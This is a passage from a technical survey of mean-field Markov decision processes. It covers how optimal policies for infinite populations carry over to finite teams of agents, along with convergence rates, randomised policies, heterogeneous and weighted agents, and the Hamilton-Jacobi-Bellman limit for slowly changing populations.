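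For the other half, Bäuerle builds policies for the finite populations whose values converge to J(μ). The controller simulates the infinite population alongside the real one. At each step it takes the optimal Q for the simulated distribution and assigns the N real agents actions that match Q as closely as possible. Without common noise, the simulated path is the same every time, so the controller can list the Q for each step in advance and then track only the time. With common noise, it has to record the shocks that have occurred. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it can't be used to determine how large N has to be.

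### Allocating actions or sampling them

To match N agents to Q, a central controller can assign the actions in the proportions Q requires, up to rounding, or each agent in state x can draw its own action from Q̄(· | x), as with the coin tosses in the previous section. Bäuerle observes that central assignment requires communication, whereas agents who sample can act on their own.

Sampling the agents' actions adds noise compared with allocating them in exact proportions. Suppose a hundred agents are at corner 2 of the triangle and the limit policy sends 60% of them towards corner 1 and 40% towards corner 3. The controller can send exactly 60 one way and 40 the other, or let each agent sample its direction. The average position at the next step is 1.9 in expectation under both methods. Its standard deviation is 0.05 with exact allocation, because each agent still arrives only with probability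 one half, and 0.07 with sampling. Both standard deviations shrink like 1/√N, so exact allocation improves the constant but not the rate.

The difference is larger when agents reach their targets with certainty, as in the static problem. Two small changes to its penalty also show why carrying a policy back takes more continuity than existence does. In the first variant, the penalty applies only when the average position is strictly below 1.5. The reward is then upper semicontinuous, and (3/4, 0, 1/4) is optimal with value 3/4. In the second, the penalty rises in a straight line from 0 at an average position of 1.6 to 1 at 1.5. That reward is continuous, and the optimum is (0.7, 0, 0.3) with value 0.7. If every agent independently samples its corner from the optimal distribution, the expected rewards are:

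| Agents | Penalty jumps at 1.5 | Penalty rises between 1.6 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Infinite | 0.75 | 0.70 |

With the jump, sampling never approaches the value of the limit, because chance pushes the average position below 1.5 almost half the time, however many agents there are. Sampling does approach the limit's value when the penalty is continuous. A controller that allocates the corners exactly gets the full 0.75 or 0.70 in every row.

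Even with the continuous penalty, the limit policy is a poor choice for a hundred agents who sample. Going to corner 1 with probability 0.6 instead of 0.7 raises their expected reward from 0.40 to 0.59. The limit policy includes no safety margin because an infinite population does not need one.

Motte and Pham (2022), in *Quantitative propagation of chaos for mean field Markov decision process*, give error bounds of the same order for both methods. Their version of central allocation chooses the list of actions whose empirical distribution, paired with the states, is closest to Q in Wasserstein distance. They warn that this list can be hard to compute. Their sampling method is easier to carry out, but the proof requires the action probabilities to change at a bounded rate as x changes, a condition that always holds for finite S. Under their definition of ε-optimal, unlike the one used so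 far, a policy may lose up to ε at each step of the Bellman equation, so its total loss can reach ε/(1 − β), or 20ε when β = 0.95.

Agents who sample still need a value of μ to put into the policy. In *Infinite Horizon Average Cost Optimality Criteria for Mean-Field Control*, Bayraktar and Kara (2023) let each agent use its own state and the observed distribution of the team. They prove that the discounted cost approaches the optimum as N grows if the state and action sets are compact and the costs and transitions are Lipschitz. An optimal policy may jump between very different choices of Q as μ varies, but the result still holds in their setting because any limit of optimal choices is optimal for the limiting μ.

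Observing μ at every step requires a coordinator or constant communication. Bayraktar and Kara note that agents can avoid this by computing the infinite population's distribution themselves, provided there is no common noise or they all observe it. *Mean-Field Systems with Heterogeneous Subteams* takes the same approach for populations with several kinds of agent, and proves that for large N the resulting policies are nearly as good as the best centralised ones. However, agents that rely on a computed distribution do not react when the real one drifts away from it.

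### How fast the error shrinks

To get a rate of convergence, one has to compare a finite population with an infinite one step by step, using propagation of chaos. Agents in a finite population influence each other through μ. As N grows, μ depends less on the idiosyncratic noise of any one agent, so the agents become independent given the common noise.

Motte and Pham prove this when all agents use the same policy and each acts on its initial information, its own past noise and the common noise, without observing any agent's state. They have in mind applications such as targeted advertising, where a person's browsing data are easier to observe than their opinions. If an agent receives the same noise in the N-agent system and the infinite one, its state in the first converges to its state in the second with probability one as N grows. The empirical distribution of states and actions also converges.

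The rate depends on two quantities. The first, M_N, measures how well N independent draws represent a distribution. It is the expected Wasserstein distance between a distribution of state-action pairs and the empirical distribution of N draws from it, for the worst possible distribution. If states and actions together have d dimensions, the order of M_N is:

| State-action space | Order of M_N |
|---|---|
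| Finite, or d = 1 | N^(−1/2) |
| d = 2 | N^(−1/2) log(1 + N) |
| d ≥ 3 | N^(−1/d) |

If a robot's state is its position in the plane and its action is a two-dimensional velocity, then d = 4. Dividing M_N by 10 then takes 10,000 times as many robots, compared with 100 times as many in a finite model. Fewer robots are needed if r and T depend only on the separate distributions of states and actions, not on how the two are paired. The state and action dimensions are then not added together, so the robot has the rate for d = 2.

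The second quantity is a Lipschitz constant K for the transitions. If two agents take the same action and have the same noise, but differ in state by a distance d and face populations that differ by W, then the expected distance between their next states is at most K(d + W). The reward must satisfy a similar condition. The theorem then bounds the difference between the N-agent value and the limit value by

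C · M_N^γ, where γ = min(1, |ln β| / (ln 2K)₊)

The subscript + means that a negative logarithm counts as zero, in which case γ = 1. The constant C does not depend on N.

The bound holds for all policies in this class at once, so it also limits the loss from carrying a policy back. Suppose no policy's value changes by more than e between the two problems. A policy that is optimal in the limit then has a value for the finite team at most e below the limit optimum. The finite team's best policy has a value at most e above its own limit value, and so at most e above the limit optimum. The limit policy is therefore within 2e of the best for the team.

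### Where the exponent comes from

Let δₜ be the expected distance at time t between an agent's state in the N-agent system and its state in the infinite one, under the same policy and the same noise. At the start δ₀ = 0. After that, a discrepancy feeds into the next step in two ways. The agent's own state is off by δₜ, and the population around it is off by at most δₜ + M_N, since the other agents' states are off too and there are only N of them. Hence

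δₜ₊₁ ≤ 2K δₜ + K M_N

If 2K > 1, the bound on δₜ grows like M_N (2K)ᵗ. If also 2K < 1/β, discounting shrinks the rewards faster than this bound grows, so the discounted sum stays of order M_N and γ = 1.

If 2K exceeds 1/β, the discounted sum of these bounds would be infinite. But states in a compact set can be at most its diameter Δ apart. Ignoring constants, the bound reaches Δ at the time t* when M_N (2K)^t* = Δ, which is

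t* = ln(Δ/M_N) / ln 2K

From then on, the two populations may have nothing in common. All that limits the damage is that the remaining rewards carry a discount of at least β^t*. Substituting t* gives

β^t* = (M_N/Δ)^(|ln β| / ln 2K)

which is the rate in the theorem. Errors compound until t*, and discounting removes the rest. (When 2K equals 1/β exactly, the same calculation leaves an extra logarithmic factor.)

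For β = 0.95 and K = 1, the exponent is γ = 0.0513/0.693 ≈ 0.074. In a finite model the bound then shrinks like N^(−0.037), so to halve it the planner needs 2^(2/γ) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁸ times as many agents. Other values of β and K give:

| β | K | γ | Factor on N that halves the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.28 | about 140 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.15 | about 9,000 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.074 | about 1.4 × 10⁸ |
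| 0.99 | 1 | 0.0145 | about 3 × 10⁴¹ |

With β = 0.95, K = 1, Δ = 1 and M_N = 0.01 (roughly ten thousand agents in a finite model), t* is between six and seven steps, and more than 70% of the discounted weight falls after t*.

### When the slow rate is real

This is a worst-case guarantee for individualised open-loop policies, and some systems perform as badly as it allows. Suppose each agent is in state 0 or 1, and let p be the share in state 1. At each step, every agent moves to state 1 with probability 2p − 1/2, clipped to [0, 1], and otherwise to state 0. The reward is 1 − |2p − 1|, which is highest when the population is evenly split. An infinite population that starts evenly split stays that way and earns 1 at every step.

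With N agents, chance creates an imbalance of order 1/√N at the first step. The imbalance then doubles on average at each step until all the agents are in the same state, after which they stay together and earn nothing. Quadrupling N halves the initial imbalance, which delays the collapse by one step. With β = 0.95, halving the lost value requires delaying the collapse by 13.5 steps, which takes about 4^13.5 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁸ times as many agents. The table gives the same factor for K = 1 because the discrepancy also doubles at every step in that case.

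If the agents also had an action that nudged p back towards one half, a controller who observed μ could prevent the collapse, but agents with individualised open-loop policies could not, because they do not see the other agents' noise that causes the imbalance. Motte and Pham (2022) allow each agent to follow its own policy and use the noise of all the others, and they obtain the same exponent. They compare one step of value iteration in the two problems instead of comparing paths, because individual agents no longer have counterparts in the infinite population. The two steps differ by at most a multiple of M_N^γ, and each contracts distances by the factor β, so the optimal values also differ by at most a multiple of M_N^γ. The exponent now comes from the limit value, which may change by as much as W^γ when μ changes by a small distance W.

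In many systems, the error is much smaller than the bound. Suppose agents move around a circular track, and each one's next position is its current position plus its action plus its own noise. Two agents with the same action and noise stay the same distance apart, so K = 1 and the theorem gives γ = 0.074 for β = 0.95. But the agents do not affect one another's movements, so under a given open-loop policy each follows the same path in a finite population as in an infinite one. The only error comes from the effect of μ on the reward, and it is of order M_N.

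The theorem does not capture this because it uses a single constant K for both the agent's own state and the population. With separate constants K₁ for the state and K₂ for the population, the same argument gives a growth factor of K₁ + K₂ instead of 2K. On the track this factor is 1, so γ = 1. If the population has a slight influence, say K₂ = 0.01, the factor is 1.01, and γ is still 1 because 1.01 is below 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05. A planner should therefore estimate the two constants separately before concluding that the limit is useless.

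### Other published rates

Several papers obtain an error of order 1/√N by restricting the model. Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2022), in *On the Near-Optimality of Local Policies in Large Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study finite state and action sets without common noise. Each agent computes the infinite population's distribution for itself and acts on that and its own state. The loss relative to the best policy that observes the real distribution is of order

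(√|S| + √|A|) / √N

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. If r and T do not depend on the distribution of actions, the term √|A| disappears.

The theorem applies only if β S_P < 1, where S_P = 1 + 2L_P + L_Q(1 + L_P), L_P measures how strongly the transition probabilities respond to the population, and L_Q measures how strongly the policies do. With β = 0.95, S_P must be below 1.053, so L_P must be below 0.027 even for policies that ignore μ. If a computer becomes infected with probability equal to the infected share, L_P = 1 and S_P is at least 3, so the theorem covers only discount factors below one third. Like 2Kβ < 1 in Motte and Pham's bound, this condition excludes systems in which errors grow faster than discounting can shrink them.

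The constants can also be large. One example has three states, rewards between −1 and 1, a Lipschitz constant of 1 for the reward, L_P = 0.01, β = 0.95 and policies that ignore μ. Without dependence on the action distribution, Mondal and colleagues' formula gives a bound of about 12,800/√N. The values of any two policies in this model differ by at most 40, so the bound is uninformative below about 100,000 agents.

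Another way to avoid the slow exponent is to stop after a fixed number of steps. Bayraktar and Kara (2026), in *Mean-Field Control with a Common Hidden State under Decentralized Observations*, consider agents who share one hidden state and receive separate noisy observations of it. Their error is of order 1/√N for any finite horizon. Compounding errors don't change this exponent, but they do affect the constant, which grows exponentially with the number of past observations that the policy uses. If the Lipschitz constant is 1/2 for the transitions and 1 for the observations, their formula has a term that doubles with each further step.

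Mekkaoui and Pham (2026), in *Non-Exchangeable Mean Field Markov Decision Processes with common noise*, extend the rate M_N^γ to agents who are not interchangeable. Each agent has a label that may affect its rewards, its transitions and its influence on others. The functions r and T may also change with N, so the bound has two extra terms, the distance between the N-agent reward function and its limit, and the corresponding distance for the transition function raised to the power γ. If these functions converge slowly, the error bound shrinks no faster than they do as N grows.

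## How the interaction and the agents' information change the answer

Before using the mean-field limit, a planner has to specify how the agents affect one another and what each agent knows when it acts. The interaction determines which distribution the planner must track, while the agents' information limits which policies they can carry out and sometimes determines whether an optimal policy exists.

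### Interaction through states and through actions

In the simplest models, r and T depend on the population only through the state distribution μ, as when a computer's risk of infection depends on the infected share of the network. Under Bäuerle's continuity and compactness assumptions, the limit problem then has an optimal policy, and adding Lipschitz conditions gives a rate of convergence.

Drivers slow down everyone else who chooses the same road at the same moment, so their travel times depend on current actions as well as states. To model this, r and T can depend on the separate distributions of states and actions, or on the joint distribution Q, which also records how the two are paired. The pairing can matter when, for example, half of all computers are infected and half install a patch. The separate distributions are the same whether the infected or the susceptible computers install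 it. But no unpatched infected computer is left to spread the attack if the infected ones install it, whereas half the population can still spread it if the susceptible ones do.

Motte and Pham let r and T depend on Q and prove, under Lipschitz conditions, that an ε-optimal policy exists. Bäuerle's model leaves out the other agents' actions, but the existence argument still works when they are included. If S and A are compact, every action is available in every state, and r and the transition probabilities are continuous in (x, a, Q), then some Q still attains the maximum in the Bellman equation for each μ.

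Dependence on Q also gives the planner a new reason to treat identical agents differently, because splitting the agents in one state between two actions can give a higher current average reward than assigning them all the same action. When r depends only on x, a and μ, the current average reward is linear in Q, so a split can help only through its effect on later distributions.

### The conditional McKean-Vlasov problem

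Motte and Pham combine this interaction with common noise. They follow one representative agent from an infinite population, whose state evolves as

xₜ₊₁ = T(xₜ, aₜ, Qₜ, zₜ₊₁, z⁰ₜ₊₁)

Here z is the agent's own noise, z⁰ is the common noise, and Qₜ is the joint distribution of xₜ and aₜ given the common noise so far. The agents are independent given the common noise and all follow the same policy, so Qₜ is also the distribution of the whole population over states and actions. This is a McKean-Vlasov process, called conditional because its distribution depends on the common shocks. The planner maximises

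E[ Σₜ βᵗ r(xₜ, aₜ, Qₜ) ]

over individualised open-loop policies, which have the form

aₜ = πₜ(Γ, z₁, …, zₜ, z⁰₁, …, z⁰ₜ)

The initial information Γ includes the agent's starting state. All agents use the same functions πₜ, but each applies them to its own Γ and its own noise. Motte and Pham have in mind a program on each person's phone that reads only that phone's data and public information.

A feedback policy has the form aₜ = f(xₜ, μₜ). A randomised feedback policy has the form aₜ = f(xₜ, μₜ, Uₜ), where each agent draws its own random number Uₜ uniformly from [0, 1].

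### When a coin toss is worth something

In ordinary Markov decision processes, randomising never raises the best achievable value. It can do so here. Consider an infinite population with a single state and two actions, left and right, where every agent earns 1 − |q − (1 − q)| if a share q goes left. The reward is 1 for an even split and 0 if everyone makes the same choice. With β = 0.9, the best values are:

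| Policy | Reward at the first step | Reward at later steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback without randomisation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open-loop, with the same Γ for every agent | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Randomised feedback | 1 | 1 | 10 |

All agents are in the same state and face the same distribution, so a deterministic feedback rule gives them all the same action at every step. Under an open-loop policy they also start with the same action, because nothing yet distinguishes them. After one step, each agent has received its own noise and can use it to randomise its action. With randomised feedback, each agent can randomise its own action from the start.

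Each agent must flip its own coin, because if they all share one, they all go left or all go right and earn nothing. A shared coin is an example of common randomisation, which, like common noise, does not average out in a large population. Carmona and Laurière pay particular attention to it.

The open-loop value of 9 does not satisfy the Bellman equation. No split is possible at the first step, so the equation would require 9 to equal 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The equation assumes that the problem after one step is the same as the original, but by then the agents have coins and the remaining problem has value 10.

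Motte and Pham give a similar example in which the reward depends only on states. Each agent's state is −1 or 1, and its action either keeps or flips the sign. The reward at each step is −1/2 if everyone is in the same state and 0 if the population is evenly split. When everyone starts in the same state and β = 0.9, the values are −5 for deterministic feedback, −0.95 for open-loop policies without initial information, and −0.5 for randomised feedback.

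Starting the agents in different states does not always help a deterministic feedback rule. In a variant, the agents start spread over the interval [2, 3], but all move to state 1 at the first step whatever they do. A feedback rule can no longer tell them apart, and they pay 1/2 at every later step. An open-loop policy still has access to their starting positions and can use them as coins. From the first step on, the discounted cost is 4.5 with deterministic feedback and 0.45 with an open-loop policy. (The paper prints a formula that would give 0.855 for the feedback cost, which contradicts its own earlier example.)

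### The lift to distributions and the Bellman equation

Motte and Pham solve the representative agent's problem by lifting it to distributions. Any policy for the agent generates a sequence of joint distributions Qₜ with first marginals μₜ. As in Bäuerle's limit problem, Qₜ determines the expected reward at time t, and Qₜ and the next common shock determine μₜ₊₁. A planner who could choose any Qₜ with first marginal μₜ would therefore do at least as well as the agent's best policy.

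For the two values to be equal, the agents must be able to produce any Q the planner chooses. Agents in state x must take each action a with probability Q̄(a | x), the conditional probability under Q. An agent can do this if it has a uniform random number U that is independent of its starting state. The agent divides [0, 1] into intervals of lengths Q̄(a | x), one for each action, and takes the action whose interval contains U. One such number is enough for the whole infinite horizon, because its digits can be split into infinitely many sequences, each forming a new independent uniform number.

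The value of the lifted problem satisfies

J(μ) = sup { ∫ r(x, a, Q) Q(dx, da) + β E[J(μ′)] }

where the supremum is over all Q with first marginal μ. Under the Lipschitz conditions behind their rate of convergence, Motte and Pham prove that this equation has exactly one bounded measurable solution and that value iteration from 0 converges to it. The solution equals the best value of an open-loop policy, provided that the initial information Γ is atomless, meaning that no single value of Γ has positive probability. The optimal value then depends on the starting state only through its distribution.

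### What the initial randomness is for

With finitely many states, the planner can always use an atomless Γ to randomize. Agents that start in the same state still have different values of Γ, and the planner can convert this remaining variation into a uniform random number. When the state space is continuous, the starting state may completely determine Γ, leaving no variation to convert, and then there may be no optimal policy.

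In Motte and Pham's example, the agents start uniformly spread over [0, 1]. At each step, each agent either stays where it is or flips the sign of its position, and the cost is the Wasserstein distance between the population's distribution and the uniform distribution on [−1, 1]. The initial cost is 1/2. If every agent flips with probability one half at the first step and never moves again, the cost is zero after that step, so this policy is optimal.

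Now suppose each agent knows only its starting position, so its choice to flip at the first step is a function of that position. After the flips, the agents occupy a set of total length 1, so they cannot be uniform on an interval of length 2. But if we divide [0, 1] into an even number of strips of width h and the agents in every second strip flip, the distance from the target is only h/2. After that step, the agents can randomize using their own noise. With β = 0.9 the loss is therefore 0.45h, or 0.0045 for strips of width 0.01. Narrower strips always reduce the loss, so no policy is optimal, and the ε-optimal policies are much more complicated than a coin toss.

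### Carrying a rule from one distribution to a nearby one

The Bellman equation gives a near-best rule for each distribution μ separately. To build a single policy from these rules, Motte and Pham choose finitely many distributions such that every μ is close to one of them, and fix a near-best rule for each. The difficulty is applying the rule for a chosen distribution ν when the population's actual distribution μ is slightly different.

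The rule for ν may not cover the states that the actual agents are in. Suppose ν puts half the population at 0.4 and half at 0.6, and its rule sends agents at 0.4 left and agents at 0.6 right. If the actual distribution μ puts everyone at 0.5, the rule doesn't apply to any agent, even though μ is only 0.1 away from ν. To fix this, each agent draws a stand-in state and follows the rule for that state. Here each agent tosses a coin to choose between 0.4 and 0.6, so half the population goes left and half goes right, as they would under ν.

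In general, an agent in state x computes its stand-in as

x′ = ζ(μ, ν, x, U)

The function ζ, called a coupling, gives the stand-ins the distribution ν across the population and keeps the average distance between x and x′ small when μ and ν are close. For states on a line, Motte and Pham construct a ζ for which this average distance is exactly W(μ, ν), the smallest possible. For other compact spaces, they prove only that the average distance tends to zero as W(μ, ν) does.

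An optimal coupling of any two given distributions has long been known to exist. To be used in a policy, ζ must also be jointly measurable in all its arguments, since otherwise the policy's expected reward might not be defined. An earlier measurable version assumed that each x could be mapped to a single fixed value. This is impossible when μ puts positive mass on a single point and ν does not, so ζ needs the random number U.

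The coupling matters because Motte and Pham assume nothing about how r and T change with the action. The agents take exactly the actions the rule prescribes for ν, and only their states differ slightly from those of the stand-ins. The Lipschitz conditions limit the effect of that difference.

### Why the policy is ε-optimal and not optimal

For any ε > 0, the construction gives a randomised feedback policy that loses at most ε at each step of the Bellman equation. The loss has three sources, each contributing at most ε/3: using a near-best rule at ν, the difference between J(μ) and J(ν), and replacing the stand-ins with the real states. A per-step loss of at most ε(1 − β) gives a policy whose total value is within ε of the optimum.

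These assumptions don't guarantee that an exact optimum exists. The Lipschitz conditions only limit the effect of changing the state and distribution while the action stays fixed, so the value can still drop suddenly at a limit of actions, as in the example with the actions 1/n.

Motte and Pham show that, with finitely many states or without common noise, the agent's problem has an optimal policy exactly when the lifted problem does, provided that the agents have the randomness described above. For continuous states with common noise, they note that their proof shows only that the optimal values are equal.

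Under Bäuerle's assumptions, which include continuity in the action, there is an optimal rule φ that assigns a single Q to each μ. The rule is deterministic because Q already specifies how the agents divide among the actions. In the left-right example, extended above to interaction through actions, φ always prescribes that half the agents go left and half go right. Motte and Pham need randomisation because each agent in their model acts on its own history, and agents with the same history would otherwise act alike.

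The two approaches are compatible if each agent has its own random numbers. A standard theorem on conditional probabilities lets us choose Q̄(a | x) to be jointly measurable in x and μ. Under Bäuerle's assumptions, an infinite population therefore has an optimal randomised feedback policy, not only ε-optimal ones. For finite N, a central controller can still do better than agents randomising independently, as it did for the five agents at corner 2 of the triangle.

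### Several classes of agents

A ride-hailing fleet may contain several types of vehicle, with different capacities and rewards. The simplest way to model them is to add a permanent class label to each agent's state, which makes the agents interchangeable again. The existence theorems then apply if r and T are continuous in the distribution of states and labels.

*On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL)* (Mondal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) bounds the approximation error for K classes of agents with sizes N₁, …, N_K. It assumes finite state and action sets, bounded rewards, and Lipschitz rewards and transitions whose form does not depend on population size. The error depends on how each class exerts its influence.

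If agents respond to the joint distribution of states and classes, each class counts in proportion to its size, and the error is of order

(√|S| + √|A|) · (√N₁ + … + √N_K) / N

If agents respond to the distribution within each class, a small class can have as much influence as a large one, and the error is of order

(√|S| + √|A|) · (1/√N₁ + … + 1/√N_K)

With 9,900 cars and 100 buses, the factor that depends on the class sizes is 0.011 in the first formula and 0.11 in the second, compared with 0.010 for 10,000 identical vehicles. The buses cause the difference between the two formulas. If each bus is late independently with probability one half, the share of buses that are late has a standard deviation of 0.05, but late buses as a share of all vehicles have a standard deviation of only 0.0005.

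The same model can be written in either form, but with different Lipschitz constants. Rewriting the first form as the second multiplies them by up to N/N_k for the smallest class, which is 100 here, and Mondal and colleagues show that bounds translated this way are generally loose. A planner should therefore use the form whose constants do not grow with the population. If agents respond only to the distribution of the whole population, regardless of class, the error has the same order as in the first formula.

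### Agents with unequal influence

Congestion at a junction depends mostly on the neighbouring junctions. Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2022), in *Can Mean Field Control (MFC) Approximate Cooperative Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL)*, model this with weights wᵢⱼ, the influence of agent j on agent i. Agent i responds to its own weighted distributions of states and actions, μⁱ and νⁱ, in which agent j counts with weight wᵢⱼ. The weights on each agent add up to 1, and so do the weights that each agent exerts on others. The reward must be affine in the distributions:

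r = c · μⁱ + d · νⁱ + g(x, a)

for fixed vectors c and d and a function g.

With this form, the weights cancel from the average reward because every agent exerts the same total influence, so averaging c · μⁱ over all agents gives c · μ. The paper concludes that the ordinary limit problem, which ignores the weights, approximates the weighted system with an error of order (√|S| + √|A|)/√N. This result assumes Lipschitz transitions and policies, and a discount factor small enough that errors are discounted faster than they grow.

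As stated, however, the theorem is false, because the transitions also depend on μⁱ and need not average out. In one counterexample, the agents are in pairs and each responds only to its partner. An agent moves to state 1 with probability s², where s is the share of state 1 in its weighted distribution, and otherwise to state 0. Its reward is s. With a single partner, s is either 0 or 1, so partners swap states at every step. If half the population starts in state 1, the average of s² over the pairs is 1/2, and the share in state 1 stays at 1/2. The limit problem uses the square of the average instead, so the share falls from 1/2 to 1/4 and then to 1/16. With β = 0.1 all the assumptions hold, but the paired agents' value is 0.556 and the limit value is 0.526, however many pairs there are.

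The cancellation does work if the reward depends on the population but the transitions and policies don't. The limit is also reasonable if the weights are spread so evenly that each μⁱ stays close to μ.

Mondal and colleagues test the mean-field approximation on firms that choose whether to invest in product quality. When the average quality of a firm's five neighbours is higher, investment raises the firm's quality by less and the firm's reward is lower. In their simulations the percentage error falls as the number of firms grows, even when they make the reward slightly non-linear by raising the local average to the power 1.1 or 1.2. But the average over five neighbours fluctuates however many firms there are, so the simulations do not show that the error tends to zero.

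*Graphon Mean-Field Control for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead gives each agent a label between 0 and 1 and replaces the weights with a graphon, a symmetric function of two labels. The planner tracks a separate state distribution for each label, so it can represent two towns whose drivers never meet. This requires infinitely many distributions, so in practice the planner has to divide the labels into a finite number of groups. Graphons suit networks in which every agent has many neighbours, which excludes the pairs above.

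### What each agent needs to observe

An agent that sees its own state and the actual distribution μ can correct for chance imbalances in the population. An agent that cannot see μ can act on the distribution computed for an infinite population, as long as it knows the starting distribution μ₀ and observes any common noise. Without common noise, its actions can be fixed in advance for each state and time.

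Mondal and colleagues study such timetables, which they call local policies, in *On the Near-Optimality of Local Policies*. Their motivation comes from systems such as networks of communicating vehicles, where the distribution may change faster than anyone can collect it. To follow a local policy, an agent needs μ₀, the transition law and its own state, but not the reward function. A local policy usually varies over time even when the policy it comes from does not, because the computed distribution changes.

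Let M bound the size of the reward, and let L_R, L_P and L_Q be the Lipschitz constants of the reward, the transition probabilities and the policies with respect to the population. The local policy's value for N agents falls short of the best by at most

(2/(1 − β)) · (M + L_R√|A|)/√N + ((√|S| + √|A|)/√N) · (2 S_R C_P/(S_P − 1)) · [1/(1 − βS_P) − 1/(1 − β)]

where

- C_P = 2 + L_P
- S_R = M + 2L_R + L_Q(M + L_R)
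- S_P = 1 + 2L_P + L_Q(1 + L_P)

As before, the bound requires βS_P < 1. The bound is about 99/√N even with two states, two actions, M = L_R = 1, L_P = 0.1, β = 0.5 and policies that ignore μ, so it guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 only when there are at least nearly a million agents.

The proof bounds the loss as it does for any limit policy applied to a finite population, because the local policy takes the same actions as the limit policy when the population is infinite.

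"Best" here means best among policies that all agents share and that are L_Q-Lipschitz in μ. The bound excludes the team's loss from giving up central assignment or policies that jump as μ changes. When βS_P exceeds 1, Motte and Pham's results still imply that individualised open-loop policies approach the fully informed optimum as N grows, but possibly very slowly.

The theorem also assumes no common noise. If there is common noise that the agents cannot observe, the loss may not shrink at all as the population grows. For example, suppose a common shock leaves either 10% or 50% of computers infected, with equal probability. A susceptible computer can protect itself at a cost of 0.2. Otherwise, it becomes infected with probability equal to the infected share, at a cost of 1. If computers observe the shock, they protect themselves only in the severe case, and the average cost per computer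 is 0.095. If they observe only their own state, their best policy is to protect themselves whenever they are susceptible, which raises the average cost to 0.14. The difference of 0.045 is the same for a hundred computers as for a million.

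## Slowly changing populations: the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman limit

In the models so far, the whole population can change state at every step, but in many large systems only a few members do. For example, a company with a million subscribers may gain or lose only a few in any minute. Gast and colleagues study this case, with one controller acting on N passive objects. As N grows, the distribution μ stops jumping and follows a differential equation. The planner can then replace the Bellman equation with a partial differential equation, which has a closed-form solution in simple cases.

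### From small steps to a differential equation

The simplest example in their paper is a company that sets one price for N customers, each either subscribed or unsubscribed. At every step, one customer picked at random reconsiders, and ends up subscribed if the price is low (α = 0) or unsubscribed if it is high (α = 1). When a share x of the customers is subscribed, the company earns x at the high price and nothing at the low price.

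The expected change in μ over one step is the drift:

F_N(μ, a) = E[ μₖ₊₁ − μₖ | μₖ = μ, aₖ = a ]

At the low price, x rises by 1/N with probability 1 − x, the probability that the chosen customer is unsubscribed. At the high price, x falls by 1/N with probability x. In both cases the expected change in x is (1 − x − α)/N.

The intensity I(N) is the order of magnitude of the share of objects that change state in one step. Formally, I(N) tends to zero as N grows, and F_N/I(N) converges to a function f(μ, a). For the company, I(N) = 1/N and f = 1 − x − α.

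Gast and colleagues let each step last I(N) units of time. For the company, one unit of time is then N steps, in which each customer reconsiders once on average. A horizon of T units contains T/I(N) steps, and each step pays I(N) r(μ, a), so the total reward stays bounded as the number of steps grows. In the limit the population follows the controlled differential equation

dμ/dt = f(μ(t), α(t))

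and the planner maximises the integral of r(μ(t), α(t)) from 0 to T. The control α is an open-loop policy, a function of time alone. Gast and colleagues require it to be piecewise Lipschitz, which means that it changes at a bounded rate apart from finitely many jumps.

The limit requires f to be Lipschitz in μ and a, and r to be bounded and Lipschitz in μ. It also requires that large groups rarely change state together. Suppose that at each step, with probability 1/N, a scandal makes every subscriber leave at once. Scandals cause at most one departure per step on average, so the drift is still of order 1/N. But on average one scandal occurs per unit of time, and each takes x to zero, however large N is. Gast and colleagues exclude such common noise by requiring the mean squared number of changes per step, divided by N² I(N), to tend to zero.

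If I(N) does not tend to zero, the limit stays in discrete time, as in the earlier section on infinite populations. *A mean field approach for optimization in discrete time* gives error bounds of order 1/√N for this case.

### The equation for the optimal value

Let u(μ, t) be the largest reward the planner can still earn from time t onwards. Over one short step, the Bellman equation is

u(μ, t) = maxₐ { I(N) r(μ, a) + E[ u(μ′, t + I(N)) ] }

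If u is smooth, the expectation is approximately

u(μ, t) + I(N) [ ∂u/∂t + ∇u · f(μ, a) ]

The next term of the expansion involves the mean square change in μ. For the company this is of order 1/N² per step, which is negligible next to I(N) = 1/N. Cancelling u(μ, t) and dividing by I(N) gives the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation:

∂u/∂t + maxₐ { r(μ, a) + ∇u · f(μ, a) } = 0, with u(μ, T) = 0

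The gradient ∇u measures how much more the planner could earn with slightly more of the population in a given state. For the company, p = ∂u/∂x is the value of extra subscribers per unit of share. The high price earns x per unit of time but loses subscribers at rate x, for a net gain of x − px. The low price earns nothing but gains subscribers worth (1 − x)p per unit of time. The high price is better whenever x > p.

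The derivation assumes that u is smooth, and often it is not. Suppose N people each use one of two file formats, and a planner wants them all to use the same one. The share x on the first format obeys the same equation, dx/dt = 1 − x − α, where α = 0 promotes the first format and α = 1 the second. The only reward is (2x − 1)² at time T, which is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if the population is evenly split. Gast, Gaujal and Le Boudec (2012), in *Optimal Mean field Limits*, allow such a final reward. The best plan is to promote whichever format is already ahead. With s units of time left, its value is

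u = (1 − 2 min(x, 1 − x) e⁻ˢ)²

This function has a kink at x = 1/2, because a small change in x in either direction makes agreement easier to reach. One unit of time before the end, its slope jumps from −0.93 to 0.93, so ∇u does not exist and the HJB equation has no ordinary meaning at that point.

The standard remedy is the viscosity solution, which replaces the derivatives of u in the HJB equation with those of smooth functions that touch u. The left-hand side must be at most zero when the function touches u from below, and at least zero when it touches u from above. Cecchin (2020), in *Finite state N-agent and mean field control problems*, studies a closely related model in continuous time and proves that the optimal value is the only viscosity solution of its HJB equation. The equation needs no conditions at the boundary of the set of distributions, because agents cannot leave an empty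 state and so no share can become negative. Cecchin also shows that the value is smooth under convexity assumptions on the costs. Another way to remove the kinks is to reward randomised actions. *Entropy-Regularized Finite-State Mean Field Control* (2026) adds such a reward and proves that the value then has Lipschitz derivatives on the whole set of distributions.

### The company's best price

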